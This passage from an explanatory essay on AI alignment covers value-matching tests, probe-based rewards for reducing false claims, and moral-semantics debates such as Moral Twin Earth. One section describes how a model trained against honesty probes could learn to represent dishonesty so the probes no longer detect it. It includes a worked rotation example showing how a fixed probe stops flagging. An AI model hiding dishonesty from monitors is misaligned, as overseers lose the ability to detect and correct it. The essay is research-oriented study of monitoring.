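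Wynn and colleagues also gave the program the human matrix itself, which is a perfect match. In 1,000 choices among new actions, the program chose one rated below 50 out of 100 by people about 3 times for fairness, 18 times for morality and 410 times for compassion. Some of those 410 may have been just below 50, or the program may have had few compassionate actions to choose from. Still, the result supports the paper's view that a match is helpful but not sufficient. When nine language models chose actions directly, the correlation between their match with people and their average score was only 0.1, partly because almost all of them did well.

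In all of these tests the correct answer was whatever people had said, so the tests can't show what happens when people are mistaken.

### Using an internal concept as a reward

More recent experiments tie training directly to a concept inside a model. They use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from the model's internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small language model from Google, to make fewer false claims:

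1. The model answered questions about subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, marked the factual claims in the answers as supported or false.
3. Probes learned to predict these marks from the model's internal activity.
4. Whenever a probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and their score formed part of the reward.

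The trained system was 58% less likely than the original model to make false claims. The probes contributed to this reduction after training by flagging claims and picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The model's own improvement accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the errors themselves.

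A probe for an internal concept can therefore supply a useful reward, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that it costs about 90 times less than using Gemini. But the probe learned the concept from labels, not from a match in geometry. If Gemini and its search results share an error, the probe can learn it too. Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes have less room to learn something unintended than a large reward model, because simple probes rely on distinctions already present in the model being probed.

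The reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, not that of the model being trained. The model being trained therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its internal activity alone, but it could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies the riskier arrangement, in which the probes read the model being trained. They score its answers for an unwanted property, such as dishonesty, and training pushes the score down. The model can lower the score by becoming more honest, or by representing dishonesty in a way that the probes no longer detect. The experiments check whether behaviour improves and whether the property is still detectable afterwards. They compare fixed probes with probes that the researchers keep updating.

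A fixed probe can stop working even if the similarity matrix stays the same. Suppose a model represents honest answers at (1, 0) and dishonest ones at (0, 1), and the probe reads the second number and flags anything above 0.5. Further training then rotates the whole space clockwise by 90°, which puts honest answers at (0, −1) and dishonest ones at (1, 0). Every distance is the same as before, but the probe no longer flags anything. Because the distances are unchanged, researchers who noticed the failure and knew which item each point represented could work out the rotation and adjust the probe.

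### Words like "good"

Whether something is a diamond doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but it is less clear that "good" or "fair" refers to anything independent of people's judgements. If they don't, an AI's concept can't match ours by referring to the same thing, and it may matter more whether the concept plays the same role.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that moral words work much as "water" does, so that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to this view in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose the property that regulates moral words on Earth depends only on how well things turn out. On Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less, a different property regulates these words, one concerning duties that hold whatever the outcome.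 People on both planets use moral words to praise, to criticise and to decide what to do.

Suppose the people of Earth conclude that sacrificing one person to save five is right, while those on Moral Twin Earth conclude that it is wrong. If moral words worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different things, as the two women were with H₂O and XYZ. Horgan and Timmons thought it far more natural to say that the groups disagree. This suggests that they share a concept because it plays the same role in guiding their choices, even though different properties regulate it.

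Philosophers have answered in several ways. David Copp (2000) argued that we could reasonably translate the other planet's word as "good" even if it refers to something different. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell (2013) argued that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, for instance about how to use it. Janice Dowell (2016) objected to the method, because speaking English makes us competent to judge English words but not words in an imaginary language. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) applied Lewis's idea that words tend to refer to natural properties. If one moral property is natural enough, both groups refer to it and really disagree, but then at least one of them is often wrong about what is good.

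The replies weaken Moral Twin Earth as an objection to Boyd, but the example is still just as worrying for AI. An AI trained on people's ratings could end up like the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth. Its concept of good might guide its choices the way ours guides our own, and might agree with our judgements about theft, kindness and most other ordinary actions, so a similarity matrix for those actions would look much like ours. In a rare case the AI might still sacrifice someone we would spare, whether we call this a disagreement or a difference in meaning. For an AI to share our concept in a way that makes it safe, its concept would need the same standards as ours as well as the same connection to praise and choice.

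Our standards also change. Demski imagines people who justify nearly all their values, from honesty to not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep the values and drop the justification, give up everything that depended on ghosts, or keep only what they think they would have valued anyway. They might not trust their first reaction. No variable in the AI's model corresponds to the ghosts, so translating the people's concepts into that model can't determine which option is right. Demski suggests that an AI could instead learn people's own standards for revising such concepts.

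Predicting human judgement may then be the right objective for "good" even though it is the wrong one for "diamond". The human simulator fails in the vault because people can be mistaken about where the diamond is. If what is good depends on what people would judge to be good if they knew the relevant facts and had thought enough, an AI should try to predict that judgement. But those facts include whether the diamond is still in the vault, so the AI would also need a concept that refers to diamonds.
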